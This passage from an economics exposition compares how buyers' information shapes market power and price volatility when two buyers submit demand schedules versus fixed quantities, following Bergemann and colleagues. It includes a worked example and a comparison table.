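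More ordinary signals narrow the range. Vives studied buyers who each see their own value with an independent error. If the buyers' values are positively correlated, *λ* must lie between 1 and 4 in the example. Bergemann and colleagues show that signals with separate errors about the shared and individual parts of the values can produce any level of market power in that range, even when all the errors are tiny. They consider only equilibria in which all buyers use straight-line schedules with the same slope, and the word "only" above refers to these equilibria.

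### Why the price cannot vary too much

The price is more predictable than market power. Adding up the two buyers' purchases shows that the price is 4/(5 + *λ*) times the average of their estimates of their own values. Each buyer makes this estimate knowing the price. If we now average over all the cases that lead to the same price, the differences between the buyers' signals drop out, and

*p* = 4/(5 + *λ*) × E[*θ̄* | *p*].

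A forecast never varies more than the thing it forecasts, so the standard deviation of the price is at most 4/(5 + *λ*) times that of the average value *θ̄*. The price reaches this limit when buyers know everything, and it can vary by any smaller amount when they know less. Since *λ* is at least −½, this multiple is at most 0.89. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the price varies less than the buyers' average value for any number of buyers.

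They warn that this depends on normally distributed signals, which make market power the same every day. With other signals, changes in market power might add to price variation.

### Comparison with choosing quantities

If the two buyers must name fixed quantities instead of schedules, neither can respond to the price. Each extra unit raises the price by 2, so *λ* is 2 and market power is ½ whatever the buyers know. The average price is then always 4/7 of the average value, or 5.14 when the average value is 9.

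But the price can now move when the average value does not. Suppose one buyer values the good at 9 + *z* and the other at 9 − *z*, where *z* has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each buyer's signal is their own value plus an error that is the same for both and has a variance of 3/7. In equilibrium, a buyer buys 9/7 units plus a sixth of the amount by which their signal exceeds 9. An error of 0.6 raises both signals by 0.6, so each buyer buys 0.1 more than with no error, and the price rises by 0.4.

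The standard deviation of the price is 0.44, the most that any signals can produce here. With schedules, the price would never move in equilibrium, because it cannot vary more than the average value, which is constant here.

Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2015), in *Information and volatility*, find the same effect in an economy where people cannot respond to prices. For any given variation in the shocks that affect everyone, the largest possible variation in total activity rises in proportion to the variance of individual shocks. This maximum occurs when people's signals mix the two kinds of shock without random error. Bergemann and Morris use it as an example of a problem whose designer is purely hypothetical.

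Each form of competition thus allows outcomes that the other rules out:

| In the two-buyer example | Buyers choose quantities | Buyers submit schedules |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | always 0.5 | anything from −0.125 up |
| Average price if the average value is 9 | always 5.14 | anything from just above 0 to 8 |
| Largest standard deviation of the price if the buyers' values always average 9 | 0.44 | 0 |
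| Largest standard deviation of the price if the values are always equal and have a standard deviation of 1 | 0.57 | 0.89 |

With schedules, market power can be slightly negative, as in the second row's highest price, if one buyer's extra purchase leads the other to cut back so much that the price falls.

When the two buyers choose quantities, signals can separately determine how closely the price follows the average value, how closely differences in purchases follow differences in values, and how closely the buyers' purchases move together. When they submit schedules, both respond to the same price, so market power and the first two relationships determine how closely their purchases move together.

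A market's organiser can choose between these limits. Bergemann and colleagues consider auctions in which the rules fix the slope of every schedule and buyers choose only how high to set it. The average price is then the same under every information structure. In the example, a rule that made each buyer cut purchases by half a unit whenever the price rose by 1 would hold *λ* at 1 and the average price at 6. Quantity competition has a slope of zero, so an organiser who uses it knows the average price in advance, but the buyers' shared mistakes can still move the price from day to day.
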